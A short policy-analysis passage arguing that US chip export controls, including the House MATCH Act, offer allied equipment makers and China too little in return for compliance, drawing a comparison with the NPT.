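Allied equipment makers get a poorer deal. The House version of the MATCH Act would require officials to report on extra incentives that might persuade these companies' governments, but it provides none. An ally's main benefit from complying would be avoiding American controls on its companies. Compensation for lost sales, or a guaranteed role in choosing which machines to restrict, would make agreement more attractive.

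China has been offered the least. It can buy chips a generation behind on terms that Washington can change at any time, and no American security guarantee could remove its wish to compete with the United States. The NPT at least committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, though they have done little about it. With the chip controls, the United States is asking China to accept a permanent disadvantage without offering any corresponding limit on American AI.
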